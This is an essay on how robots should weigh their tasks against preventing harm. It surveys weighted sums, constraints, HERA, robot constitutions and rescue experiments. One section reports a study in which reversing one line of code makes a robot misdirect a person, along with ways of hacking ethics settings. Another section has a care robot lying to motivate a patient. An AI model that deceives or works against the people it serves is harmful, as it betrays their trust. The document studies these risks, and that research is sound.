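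Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) proved a general form of this in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* for automated driving, where safety ranks above traffic law and traffic law above comfort. Engineers commonly give each level a much larger weight than the next, such as 100, 10 and 1. This can fail even for proportional penalties, because every level must also outweigh the driving goal. In some of their cases, the comfort weight had to be at least about 89, but the usual practice set it to 10. In their simulated drives, no single set of weights matched strict priority throughout an episode, and a typical set stopped matching at the next sampling step.

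Veer and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding a self-driving car mainly for whether it keeps each rule. The reward for a rule exceeds the combined rewards for all the rules below it. They used powers of 2.01, so with three rules the rewards are about 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01, and keeping the top rule beats keeping the other two. The severity of a violation is used only to break ties, which is a real drawback for a robot that has to choose between a bump and a fatal fall.

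### Who sets the weight

The main objection to a weighted sum is that someone has to decide how many seconds an injury is worth. That person will usually work for the manufacturer or the hospital and will not be the one who gets hurt. Rolf and Crook warn in *What if* that an ethical system fixed in advance may reflect its designers' preferences more than those of the people subject to the robot's actions.

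Defenders reply that strict priority also gives preventing harm a weight, an unlimited one, and that refusing to name a figure does not make the patient's wait for blood harmless. This seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular finite weight is better. An unlimited weight needs no estimate, and its mistakes are predictable because they always involve the robot leaving its task too often, whereas a finite weight can be too high or too low.

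Designers might take the relative weight of task and harm from human behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that engineers who tune weights for self-driving cars by hand have few intuitive guidelines, and describes methods that infer the weights from recordings of expert drivers. Recordings show what people do under time pressure, which they may not defend afterwards. The recordings will also contain few cases of someone abandoning a delivery to save a stranger.

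The numbers can also come from users, as in the simulations in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026). Each user ranks considerations from 1 to 5. In one example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks to go to a pharmacy. Alice's ranks give her request 4 + 3 = 7 points and Bob's request 2. Bob's ranks give her request 8 and his own 4, so the robot stays with Alice. With ten fictional users, the robot's choices matched the researchers' hand-worked answers in all 90 test cases, which confirms that the software applied the ranks correctly.

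The ranks compare people's claims on the robot's time but provide no way to convert between seconds and injuries. Built-in rules can override the ranks in an emergency. The woman near the hole may not be a registered user. Designers also choose which considerations appear on the list. Reichert and colleagues caution that designers may build in their own beliefs without noticing, and recommend involving ethicists or groups of users.

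Designers could also derive the weight from cases by asking the people who use a corridor how likely a bump would have to be before the robot should take the 20-second detour. An answer of 1% implies a weight of 20 / 0.04 = 500 seconds per point. But on the original scale, this weight makes preventing a certain death worth only 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, which the same people would surely reject. The designer would then have to raise the score for a fatal fall and ask them about new cases.

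## The view that consequences count only within prohibitions and commitments

A constrained rule, like a strict priority rule, discards some actions before it compares the rest. A strict priority rule discards only actions with worse predicted results for people, whereas a prohibition or commitment can exclude even the action with the best results.

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard describes a case where this view seems right. A self-driving car is taking an injured passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die, but if it drives on, it will run over and kill the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car should have to stop, and that we should not be happy with a car with no constraint against running people over.

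The strict priority rule and the weighted-sum rule could both make the car run over the pedestrian. If a death has a harm score of 10, stopping and driving on are equally bad, and the goal of reaching the hospital breaks the tie in favor of driving on. With two injured passengers, stopping has a harm score of 20 and driving on has a score of 10, so the car drives on even without a tie-break. Raising the score for a death would not change this, because both totals would rise in the same proportion.

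### Doing harm and allowing harm

Woollard's explanation is that the car would do harm by driving on, but would only allow harm by stopping. *The New Trolley Problem* isolates this difference with two cases. Bob has a poisonous snakebite and will die unless he reaches a hospital quickly. In the first case, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but would then reach the hospital too late. The same two people are at risk in both cases, but intuitively Bob may not push the boulder in the first and may drive on in the second.

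The woman walking towards the hole is like Victor in the second case, because the danger to her does not come from the robot. A designer who accepts the distinction could let a robot with an urgent delivery pass her by, but not knock her into the hole to save time.

Whether an agent does harm or merely allows it does not depend simply on whether the agent moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's example of a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills the person, although he does nothing, because the train acts on his behalf. Similarly, a robot that fails to brake does harm rather than allowing it.

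The question is harder if the robot has already blocked the woman's path and then leaves to finish its delivery while she is still trying to walk on. Its departure removes a barrier between her and the hole. On Jeff McMahan's account, removing a barrier counts as allowing harm rather than doing it if the agent supplied the barrier and it either needs the agent's continuing effort or is not yet in operation. The departing robot would therefore allow her fall. A robot that pushed aside somebody else's safety rail to shorten its route would do harm, even though she would score 10 in both cases.

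Philosophers disagree about whether the difference between killing and letting die matters morally. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that the example doesn't test this because neither man has any justification. This reply seems good, and it fits the robot's situation because a decision rule has to settle what would justify an action, not whom to blame afterwards.

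Quinn also made the positive argument that if others may injure a person whenever they stand to gain more than she would lose, her body belongs to the community and not to her. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that many other rules would also give her some special say over her body, such as a rule that protected only its upper half, so Quinn had not shown what is special about a right against interference. Woollard answered that doing harm intrudes on what belongs to the victim, whereas a duty to prevent harm intrudes on what belongs to the person who must help.

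That last point is weaker for a robot, which has no life of its own to protect from other people's demands. Frances Kamm notes that arguments based on the victim's status may apply to both machines and people, while arguments based on the agent's point of view may not apply to machines without experiences. A robot may therefore have as much reason as a person not to do harm, but less excuse for allowing it. Woollard concludes that there must be a constraint against self-driving cars doing harm, but that its exact form is unsettled.

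Giving an extra-high harm score to any death that a robot causes does not reproduce the constraint within a consequentialist rule. A robot following that rule would run over one pedestrian to stop another robot from running over two. The constraint forbids this because it limits what each robot may do, rather than requiring it to minimise the number of violations.

### Harm as a means

The doctrine of double effect makes a different distinction, between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers who expect to kill the same number of civilians. One wants the deaths in order to break the enemy's will. The other is attacking a military target and would succeed just as well if the civilians had left. According to the doctrine, the second bomber may be justified where the first is not, if the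 military gain is important enough. Many defenders add that he must try to limit the deaths.

Suppose a heavy cart is rolling towards five people in a hospital corridor. A robot could steer it into a side passage, where it would hit one man, or shove the same man in front of the cart to stop it. Both actions lead to one death instead of five, so a consequentialist rule ranks them equally. Under the doctrine, the shove is wrong because the robot would be using the man's body to save the others.

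Double effect does not easily account for rescues that hurt the person rescued, such as the collision that keeps the woman out of the hole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The surgeon deliberately imposes a smaller risk as the means of removing a larger one. This is surely permissible, but the doctrine cannot explain why.

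Both distinctions depend on how a harm comes about. A consequence engine that outputs only harm scores omits this information, so the decision rule cannot recover it, whatever weights it uses. A designer who wants a constrained rule has to give the robot a model of what causes what.

### One lie under two principles

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes software that tests whether an action is permissible under several ethical principles. The user supplies a model that lists the possible actions and their consequences, shows which causes which, gives each a utility, and states what each action is intended to achieve.

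In one of Lindner and colleagues' examples, a care robot is trying to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It could tell him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The lie would give him a false belief, which would motivate him to exercise, which would make him healthy. They assign the false belief a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5.

HERA's utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility. Lying has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4, while not lying leaves Mr Smith in poor health and has a total utility of −5. Under this principle, the robot must therefore lie. The principle of double effect does not permit the lie, because it fails one of the principle's five conditions.

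| Condition for a permissible action | Does the lie meet it? |
|---|---|
| The action is not bad in itself | Yes, if only its consequences have negative utility |
| The agent intends no bad consequence | Yes; the robot intends only his health |
| The agent intends some good consequence | Yes; his health |
| No bad consequence is a means to a good one | No; his health depends on the false belief |
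| The good consequences outweigh the bad | Yes; the total is 4 |

To test the fourth condition, HERA switches off the false belief in the model and recalculates the consequences. Without that belief, Mr Smith no longer exercises or becomes healthy, so the false belief was a necessary step. The robot can report which condition failed. Since the two principles disagree, it could also pause and ask a person what to do.

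The same test gives a strange result when an overloaded boat is sinking and throwing the biggest person overboard would save the other three. HERA permits this under double effect because he would drown anyway if the boat sank, so the test does not count throwing him into the sea as the cause of his death. This flaw matters for rescue robots, which mostly deal with people who are already in danger. If a robot predicted that someone would die anyway, the test would let it use that person as a means of saving others.

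The verdict can also depend on how the user describes an action. Lindner and colleagues model refraining as an action with no direct consequences. Refraining can therefore let harm happen but never directly cause it, and double effect does not apply to it. If the user modelled the hospital car's choice as braking or refraining from braking, the principle would not forbid running over the pedestrian. The user has to settle the disputed question of what counts as doing harm before applying the principle.

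Later software has added principles but still depends on the model. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) extends HERA to Kant's requirement to treat people never merely as means, but the user has to write the causal model first. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a re-implementation called Juno, with a double-effect model for a smart home that controls the lights during a fire.

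### Rules in ordinary language

Language models let people give a robot rules in plain English, without a causal model for each situation. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, from Google DeepMind, calls such a set of rules a constitution. The rules go at the start of the prompt for the AI model that directs the robot. Google's models wrote many of the rules from images of homes and offices and from hospital injury reports.

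These constitutions combine prohibitions with harm reduction. Many of the rules are meant to rule out undesirable actions, but one requires the robot to "identify and address potential hazards". In the tests, a model classified instructions as undesirable or not, given a description of the situation. One example was telling a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The highest agreement with human judgements, 84.3%, came from generated constitutions, which did better than human-written ones or none. Automatic revision raised the score of one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%.

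A high score shows that a model can recognise a bad instruction, but it gives little evidence about whether a robot would leave a legitimate task to help someone, or whom it would let down by leaving.

### The person the robot was sent to help

Suppose a nurse sends a robot to take an inhaler to a man with asthma and tells him it is coming. He stops calling for help, and the nurse turns to her other patients. If the robot then diverts to help someone else, the man may be worse off than if nobody had sent it.

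A consequentialist can count this harm if the robot's forecast includes it. A defender of commitments thinks the man has a claim to the robot's help even when someone else would benefit just as much. The robot itself may owe him nothing, but the hospital owes him help and is relying on the robot to provide it. In practice, commitment also stops a robot from switching back and forth between two people.

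Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested the effects of prohibitions and commitments separately in their search-and-rescue simulation. A rescue vehicle moves over a 20 by 20 grid containing five victims and five randomly placed 4 by 4 hazard zones. The user assigns it one victim. It can carry two people at a time and has to take them to a safe haven in one corner. Any victim it does not pick up within 45 time units dies.

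They compared five agents:

- The amoral agent goes straight for the assigned victim and ignores hazards and other people.
- The utilitarian agent also diverts to other victims within five cells when this raises its utility score.
- The deontic agent pursues only the assigned victim and keeps out of hazard zones.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent diverts to other victims but keeps out of hazard zones.
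- The dutiful agent does the same, but only if it can still rescue the assigned victim afterwards, and at most once per mission.

The utility of a state *s* is:

U(*s*) = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

Before diverting, an agent imagines the state *s*′ in which it has just picked up the extra victim, and compares it with the present state *s*. The acceptance conditions are:

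- Utilitarian: U(*s*′) > U(*s*)
- Utilitarian-deontic: Allowed, and U(*s*′) > U(*s*)
- Dutiful: Allowed, and CanStillSucceed, and U(*s*′) > U(*s*)

"Allowed" means the extra victim is not in a hazard zone. "CanStillSucceed" means the agent could divert and still reach the assigned victim before the deadline. The utilitarian agent does not divert to people inside hazard zones either, but it will drive through a zone on the way to someone else.

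Each agent attempted the same 1,000 random scenarios with and without a time penalty for moving into a hazard cell. The penalty increased the time for that move from one unit to six. The move counted as a rule violation in both conditions.

| Agent | Assigned victim rescued, with penalty | Assigned victim rescued, without penalty | Average number of victims rescued | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
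| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 | At most 1 | Some |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 0.633 | More than the amoral agent, with penalty | Most of the five, with penalty |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 | At most 1 | None |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Relatively low | 0.507 | 1.361 without penalty | None |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 | Highest of the five with penalty; 1.540 without | None |

### The cost of the prohibition

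With the penalty, the ban on hazards seems to help. The deontic agent rescued the assigned victim more often than the amoral agent, because the longer route around a hazard was often quicker. But this is a consequentialist reason for avoiding hazards.

The ban can leave victims unrescued when it brings no such benefit. With the penalty removed, the amoral agent rescued every assigned victim, while the deontic agent failed to rescue 189 in 1,000. The hazard zones covered up to 80 of the 400 cells, or 20%, so most of these victims were probably inside a zone that the agent refused to enter. The dutiful agent had the same completion rate, probably for the same reason, since the ban overrides its commitment to the assigned victim.

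A real fire could destroy the vehicle and kill anyone on board, which would justify some caution, although people inside hazard zones are often the ones who most need rescuing. A ban on harming the pedestrian in the road protects him from the car, but a ban on entering a hazard zone protects nobody when the hazard has no effect. The second ban is therefore a poor example of the kind of prohibition that philosophers defend.

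### What the utility score leaves out

The utilitarian agent does poorly with assigned victims largely because of where its forecast ends. Suppose 20 time units have passed. John, the assigned victim, is 22 moves away, and Sheila is five moves away in the opposite direction. If the vehicle carries on, it will reach John at time 42, just in time. If it diverts, it will reach Sheila at time 25 and John at time 52, seven units too late.

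The agent evaluates consequences only up to the moment when Sheila is on board. Carrying her adds 50 points and the trip subtracts 5, so the diversion raises utility by 45 and the agent accepts it. John is still alive at that point, so the score does not include the 100 points for his death.

This happens every time, because all the victims have the same deadline. If the vehicle reaches an extra victim before the deadline, everyone else who was waiting is still alive too, so the term for deaths can never count against a successful diversion. Extra victims are at most five cells away, so the points lost to the extra time are usually few compared with the 50 gained for picking one up. The agent will therefore accept almost any diversion that its other conditions allow.

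The utilitarian-deontic agent has the same blind spot. The dutiful agent does not, because its extra test checks what will happen to the assigned victim after the pick-up. This test adds a commitment but also makes the agent predict further ahead, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Separating them would require a utilitarian agent that predicts each plan's results through to the final delivery, and none of the five agents is of this kind.

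The experiment is also a weak argument against consequentialism, because a consequentialist choosing between these two agents would choose the dutiful one, which rescued more people. Without the penalty, the dutiful agent rescued 1.540 people per mission, of whom 0.811 were assigned victims and 0.729 were others. The utilitarian-deontic agent rescued 1.361, of whom 0.507 were assigned victims and 0.854 were others. The dutiful agent rescued fewer unassigned victims, but its additional rescues of assigned victims more than made up the difference.

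However, a longer forecast would not always lead the utilitarian agent back to John. Whether it goes to him or to Sheila, it saves one and the other dies. But Sheila is much closer, and after picking her up at time 25, the vehicle would have 20 time units left to find another victim. A far-sighted utilitarian agent would therefore have good reason to choose to abandon John, which the short-sighted agent does by mistake.

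If Sheila is with another victim and the vehicle has room for both, a utilitarian agent will take them and let John die, while the dutiful agent will leave them and go to John. This is the real disagreement, and counting rescued victims cannot settle it. Going to John seems hard to defend if nobody has told him that help is coming and his only claim is that a user happened to select him first. It is easier to defend if he turned down another rescue because he was promised this one. Even then, most people would want the agent to break the commitment if that would save enough others, perhaps ten, and a designer would have to decide how many are enough.

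## The view that robots should not be given such rules

Each of the three rules requires a designer to settle moral questions in advance, such as how many lives would justify breaking a promise. Some critics conclude that nobody should build a robot to act on the answers. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) object to building artificial moral agents, which they define as robots that reason morally about a situation without real-time human input, in a way that goes beyond safety and security. They examine the reasons researchers give for building such robots, find them all weak, and ask for better ones. Until then, they want a moratorium on commercialising robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

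### Guards, rails and restricted workplaces

A common reason for building moral machines is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that lawn mowers and lift doors can hurt people too, and that engineers have always dealt with this by adding safety features or limiting where people use the product. For example, mowers have guards over their blades, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries.

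Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject the claim that robots in places like hospitals will inevitably need moral reasoning. They argue that a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. For example, the software Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. Some researchers also argue that complex robots need moral competence because their designers cannot predict what they will do. But AlphaGo's designers cannot predict its next move either, and nobody worries about this because it only plays Go.

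On this approach, someone should put a rail around the hole. The rail would protect the woman even when no robot was nearby, without relying on a forecast. But someone has to know about the hole beforehand, and a rail can't help a three-year-old who already has a pill in their mouth. The mower's guard is also a poor model for rescue, since it protects people only from the mower. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, point out that a merely safe robot might never push you into a river, but would not try to save you if you fell in.

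Formosa and Ryan also discuss Robbins's later proposal to "envelop" AI systems, as a dishwasher encloses dishwashing in a box. Self-driving cars would get their own zones, without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this could lead to more deaths by leaving everyone else exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car could still break down in front of another inside the zone. A hospital could more easily keep its robots in service corridors, where they would rarely need a rule for diversions but would also rarely help anyone.

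### What robots do not understand

Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, argues that some decisions about people require an understanding of the social situation, which robots lack. A robot teacher would have to judge which behaviour to punish, and a robot bartender whom to stop serving. She thinks this gap may have a biological basis. The philosopher Patricia Churchland traces morality in mammals to caring for their young and feeling distress when they are threatened. A robot has no living body and cannot care even about itself. Sharkey therefore thinks it more responsible to keep robots out of such roles than to continue trying to make them ethical.

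Google DeepMind's tests of robot constitutions suggest that language models have since become much better at one part of this task, judging which instructions are undesirable. Sharkey could reply that recognising a bad instruction does not require caring about anyone, but then she would need to explain why a robot has to care to decide well.

Her argument does not clearly rule out the rescue at the hole. She thinks Winfield and colleagues' robots address safety rather than ethics, because keeping a proxy human out of a hole requires understanding only the physical surroundings. This distinction is hard to maintain with real people. If the woman is approaching the hole to repair it, the robot has to interpret what she is doing. If it can save her only by knocking into her, somebody has to judge whether that is acceptable.

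### The shell game

A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will hurt her. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and the player bets on which one. The player has a robot assistant, Walter, who can see the ball with X-ray vision and points out the correct cup whenever she is about to choose the wrong one.

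In the laboratory, two NAO humanoid robots played the parts of Walter and the player. Two marked places on the floor stood for the cups, and a robot chose one by walking onto it. The proxy human set off towards one of them without knowing which was correct. The assistant knew, and inferred from the proxy's direction of movement where it was going. About once a second, it simulated five actions:

- doing nothing;
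- walking to the left-hand place;
- walking to the right-hand place;
- pointing to the left-hand place;
- pointing to the right-hand place.

The simulation modelled the proxy as going wherever the assistant pointed and included the robots' half-metre safety stop. The software then used Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier safety formula to score each robot by its predicted distance from the wrong place, with greater distances scoring higher.

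One line of code combined the proxy's score, *q*(human), and the assistant's score, *q*(robot), into a value for each action. If the best and worst values differed by more than 0.2, the software made the assistant take the action with the best value. Vanderelst and Winfield produced three versions of the assistant by changing only that line.

| Version | Value of an action | Proxy starts towards the correct place | Proxy starts towards the wrong place |
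|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*(human) | Assistant does nothing; proxy arrives | Assistant points to the correct place; proxy switches to it |
| Competitive | *q*(robot) | Assistant goes there itself and blocks the proxy | Assistant goes to the correct place; proxy continues to the wrong one |
| Aggressive | −*q*(human) | Assistant points to the wrong place; proxy switches to it | Assistant does nothing; proxy continues to the wrong place |

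The paper shows three runs for each of the six cases and gives no success rate. The competitive assistant ignored the proxy's interests, while the aggressive one worked against them and gained nothing for itself. Adding a minus sign was enough to turn the helpful version into the aggressive one.

Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming require the same forecasts. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, warns that the change could also happen by accident, because a typing error that still leaves valid code could reverse the priorities of Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier robot, which was programmed with Asimov's laws.

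The experiment shows what someone with access to the code could do, but it included no attack on an ordinary robot for comparison. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an ethical robot would be much easier to turn into a weapon than an ordinary one, because the ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules that an attacker can change. This is plausible for deception, which requires a model of what the victim wants, but less plausible for a car, which an attacker could drive into a crowd.

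### Safeguards and their limits

A dishonest manufacturer could build in subtle misbehaviour to exploit its customers. Vanderelst and Winfield see no technical remedy for this, though standards for ethical robot design and the fear of exposure might discourage it. Users or technicians could also choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. To prevent this, Vanderelst and Winfield propose fixing the robot's ethics in the code, where neither group can change them. This would rule out schemes like that of Reichert and colleagues, in which users themselves rank the considerations.

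They regard hacking as the most serious risk, because an attacker could change the ethics settings of an entire fleet of driverless cars. A manufacturer could encrypt the rules or have each robot check them against a secure server, but determined attackers might steal the keys. Formal verification would not solve this either, since it covers only the program the designers checked, not a version altered later.

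In an earlier version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) proposed disabling the robot altogether if its check against the server failed. In the 2018 version, the robot instead carries on without its ethical behaviour, so it would let the woman fall into the hole. In 2016 they still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation prevented misuse, but in 2018 they wrote that, even with strong governance, the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raised "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

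Miller and colleagues, whom Sharkey cites, would call a machine's decision ethical only if the machine could reconsider it and reprogram itself to do better next time. A robot whose rules are fixed in its code could not meet this standard, but one that can rewrite its own rules is harder to secure, which will worry other critics.

### Usefulness without moral agency

Winfield defended a modest claim for his robots in an article on Robohub, using the philosopher James Moor's four categories of ethical agent. Any machine with ethical consequences, such as a knife, is an ethical impact agent. A robot designed to stop when someone steps in front of it is an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical agent reasons about ethics, and a full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, as an adult human can.

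Winfield classed his robot as an explicit ethical agent, but also called it an "ethical zombie" because its programmed rules dictate its choices and it cannot justify those choices. He still thought that explicit ethical agents had huge potential for good. Sharkey suggests that the robot may instead be an implicit ethical agent, like a cash machine that dispenses the right amount of money.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. In one reply, Ben Byford sees little to gain from arguing about whether to call a robot safe or ethical if it behaves the same either way. In another, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson argue that machines can act ethically without feelings, and that acting well may include doing some harm. A robot looking after a child might rightly push him over to stop him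 running in front of a car.

Winfield is more cautious in his reply there than in his earlier article. He remains sceptical about using such robots in the real world and values them mainly as a way to study moral behaviour. He considers the call for a moratorium premature because the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. If such robots ever became practical, he would want public consultation first.

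### The robot that does nothing

Formosa and Ryan think some machines, such as toasters, need only be safe and don't have to make moral decisions. They think a machine may need to make such decisions when doing nothing would allow harm, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with something else, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Even then, they think the machine should decide only if leaving the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. A robot near the hole would often meet this condition, because a nurse could hardly assess the situation in the few seconds before the woman falls.

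A designer who leaves out the rescue rule is still making a moral choice. Fabio Fossa argues in Poulsen and colleagues that if a task requires moral judgement when people do it, automating the task hands that judgement to the machine as well. The designer can ignore that part of the task, but the robot will still either stop for someone in danger or drive past.

A sceptic can accept this and reply that people made the choice in advance, with time to think and consult, as they should. The reply is strong if the robot cannot detect the hole, but weaker if its software has already predicted the fall and its designers have programmed it to ignore the prediction. Even then, the argument shows only that doing nothing is not neutral, not that the forecast is reliable enough to act on.

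A robot could also shout a warning and leave the decision to the woman, much as Corti leaves it to the operator. Shouting barely interrupts the task, so the designer can avoid most of the dispute about weights. But a toddler may not understand the warning, and the robot still has to decide which dangers are worth mentioning.

### Who answers for the choice

Suppose a robot stops a woman from reaching a hole but breaks her wrist. Both sides of this debate would mostly blame people, not the robot. Sharkey says the people who develop and deploy a robot remain responsible for what it does, and fears that calling it ethical will help them forget this. She cites Deborah Johnson's example of a landmine. The people who built and laid the mine are responsible even though they are far away when it explodes, and they would be even if it assessed the situation before detonating. The Andersons also want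 a machine's designers and builders to be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

When a robot following such a rule breaks someone's wrist, it is hard to say which people are responsible. One engineer may have written the harm scores, a hospital manager may have set the weight, and a nurse may have sent the robot down that corridor, but none of them chose to injure anyone. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap, because nobody seems fully responsible for what the robot did.

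Formosa and Ryan think regulation can fill the gap. They compare the robot's owner to a dog owner, who can be responsible for the dog without fully controlling it. They also mention a proposal to require users of self-driving cars to pay a tax or buy insurance. Insurance would compensate the woman, but it would not satisfy people who want someone punished.

How people assign blame could also affect which robots get built. If a robot breaks someone's wrist while stopping them from falling into a hole, the injury is easy to trace to the robot. If the robot had not intervened, people would probably have blamed the fall on whoever left the hole uncovered. Manufacturers that have to pay only for injuries their robots cause may therefore find it safer to leave out the rescue rule.

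### Objections to consequentialist rules in particular

A robot that followed only prohibitions and promises would also lack moral understanding, and someone would still have to answer for its mistakes. It could be misused in the same way if it predicted what people want. The *Dark Side* experiment used a numerical score, but an attacker could corrupt a strict priority rule just as easily by making its filter keep the actions that are worst for people.

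Forecasting and scoring outcomes cause more trouble for consequentialist rules than for others. Sharkey, drawing on Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*, says that a utilitarian robot has to predict the effects of its actions and then judge how good they are, which is even harder. She also notes that a robot could cause psychological trauma or injuries that appear much later, which a ten-second simulation of people's movements would not show. A rule such as "warn anyone within two metres of a marked hole" avoids both problems, but may produce many useless warnings. Not all rules of duty are this simple, and Sharkey reports that Kant's categorical imperative seems as intractable for a programmer as utilitarianism.

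One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's examples supports weighing consequences. A woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser prevents the engine from starting. They use the case to show how unclear the right programming can be. But a fixed prohibition stops her from leaving, and a rule that compared the likely outcomes might let her go.

Another of Formosa and Ryan's examples is harder for a consequentialist. An elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and a robot that considers only health will refuse. Formosa and Ryan think a relative should usually fetch the drink, to respect the person's autonomy. Similarly, if the woman at the hole is an engineer who intends to climb into it, a robot that scores only injuries may keep blocking her way. The designer could add a penalty for overriding someone's wishes, but would then have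 to decide how many points of harm the penalty should equal.

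## One person in danger and whether the robot can prevent the harm

A rule for when a robot should leave its task to prevent an injury is useful only if the robot can predict the injury and arrive in time to prevent it. Someone who doubts that robots can do this may reject all such rules, whether they use strict priority, weighted sums or constraints, without settling any moral question. The main evidence that robots can do this comes from two sets of laboratory experiments, one with wheeled robots in 2014 and one with humanoid robots in 2017.

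### The wheeled robots of 2014

Winfield and colleagues used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was virtual, a 60-centimetre square of floor. According to Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), the team gave the rescuing robot the hole's location. An external tracking system supplied the proxy human's position and direction, and the robot used its own infra-red sensors only to avoid obstacles at close range. The simulator needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so it ran on a laptop connected by WiFi.

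The proxy was another e-puck, without a consequence engine or any information about the hole. It drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles.

The rescuing robot's engine made a new forecast every half-second, looking 10 seconds ahead. Its simulation ran at 600 times real time, so it could simulate about 30 actions per forecast, at a sixtieth of a second each. This estimate leaves out the time needed to score the results, which Winfield and colleagues considered negligible.

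In 10 seconds the proxy moved about 0.7 metres and the rescuer at most 1 metre. People ordinarily walk much faster, at about 1.3 metres a second, so a person would cover 65 centimetres between one forecast and the next, which is more than the width of the hole.

In the first trial, the robot was alone, and the straight route to its goal led into the hole. It went around the hole in every run. In the second trial, the proxy started facing the hole. In a typical run, the robot set off towards its goal, turned to intercept the proxy after about 4 seconds and met it at 5.6 seconds. The proxy's obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and the robot reached its goal at 14.8 seconds.

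The robot saved the proxy every time, although Winfield and colleagues do not say how many runs there were. It did so without the collision they scored at 4 in their example, because they had programmed the proxy to turn away when the robot came close.

### The humanoid robots of 2017

Vanderelst and Winfield repeated the rescue with two NAO humanoids and added orders. Two small tables marked places A and B, one of which counted as dangerous. The proxy could say "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", and the other robot's speech recognition turned the order into a new goal. The four experiments used the same code and differed only in the robots' goals, the dangerous place and the orders.

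| Experiment | Dangerous place | Proxy human | Robot's initial goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | B | Stood still | B | Went to A instead |
| 2. Obedience | B | Stood still and ordered the robot to B | B | Went to B |
| 3. Rescue | A | Walked towards A | B | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |
| 4. Rescue against an order | A | Ordered the robot to B, then walked towards A | B | Stopped the proxy, then went to B |

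The first experiment showed that the robot would protect itself when nothing else was at stake, and the second showed that an order overrode this. In the third, the robot put the proxy's safety above its own, since it had to go closer to the danger than the proxy did. In the fourth, it put rescue above obedience, but the conflict was mild because the rescue only delayed carrying out the order. In the 2016 version of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield also ran the fourth experiment with the danger at B. The robot then left the proxy alone and walked to B as ordered, so it was not simply blocking anyone who moved.

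Vanderelst and Winfield plotted five runs of each experiment and reported no failures in them. Problems appeared only when they added a second proxy human. But ten successful rescues are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed a quarter of the time would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056).

### Getting there first

Suppose a person walking at speed *v* is a distance *L* from some point on her path, and a robot with speed *u* is a distance *D* from the same point. Ignoring delays, the robot gets there first if

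*D* < (*u* / *v*) × *L*

The humanoid rescuer walked at up to 0.08 metres a second and the proxy at up to 0.03, so the rescuer could start 2.7 times as far from the meeting point as the proxy and still reach it in time. Vanderelst and Winfield had slowed the proxy to give the rescuer this advantage. For the wheeled robots, the ratio of speeds was about 1.4.

The robot may be slower than a real person. In *CALM* (2026), a study of a humanoid approaching seated people, the robot walked at 0.4 metres a second. The ratio of its speed to an ordinary walker's was about 0.3, though the study set that speed and the robot may be able to walk faster. If the woman is 3 metres from the hole, she will reach it in 2.3 seconds. At 0.4 metres a second, the robot can cover only 0.9 metres in that time, or about 0.7 metres if it has to wait half a second for the next forecast.

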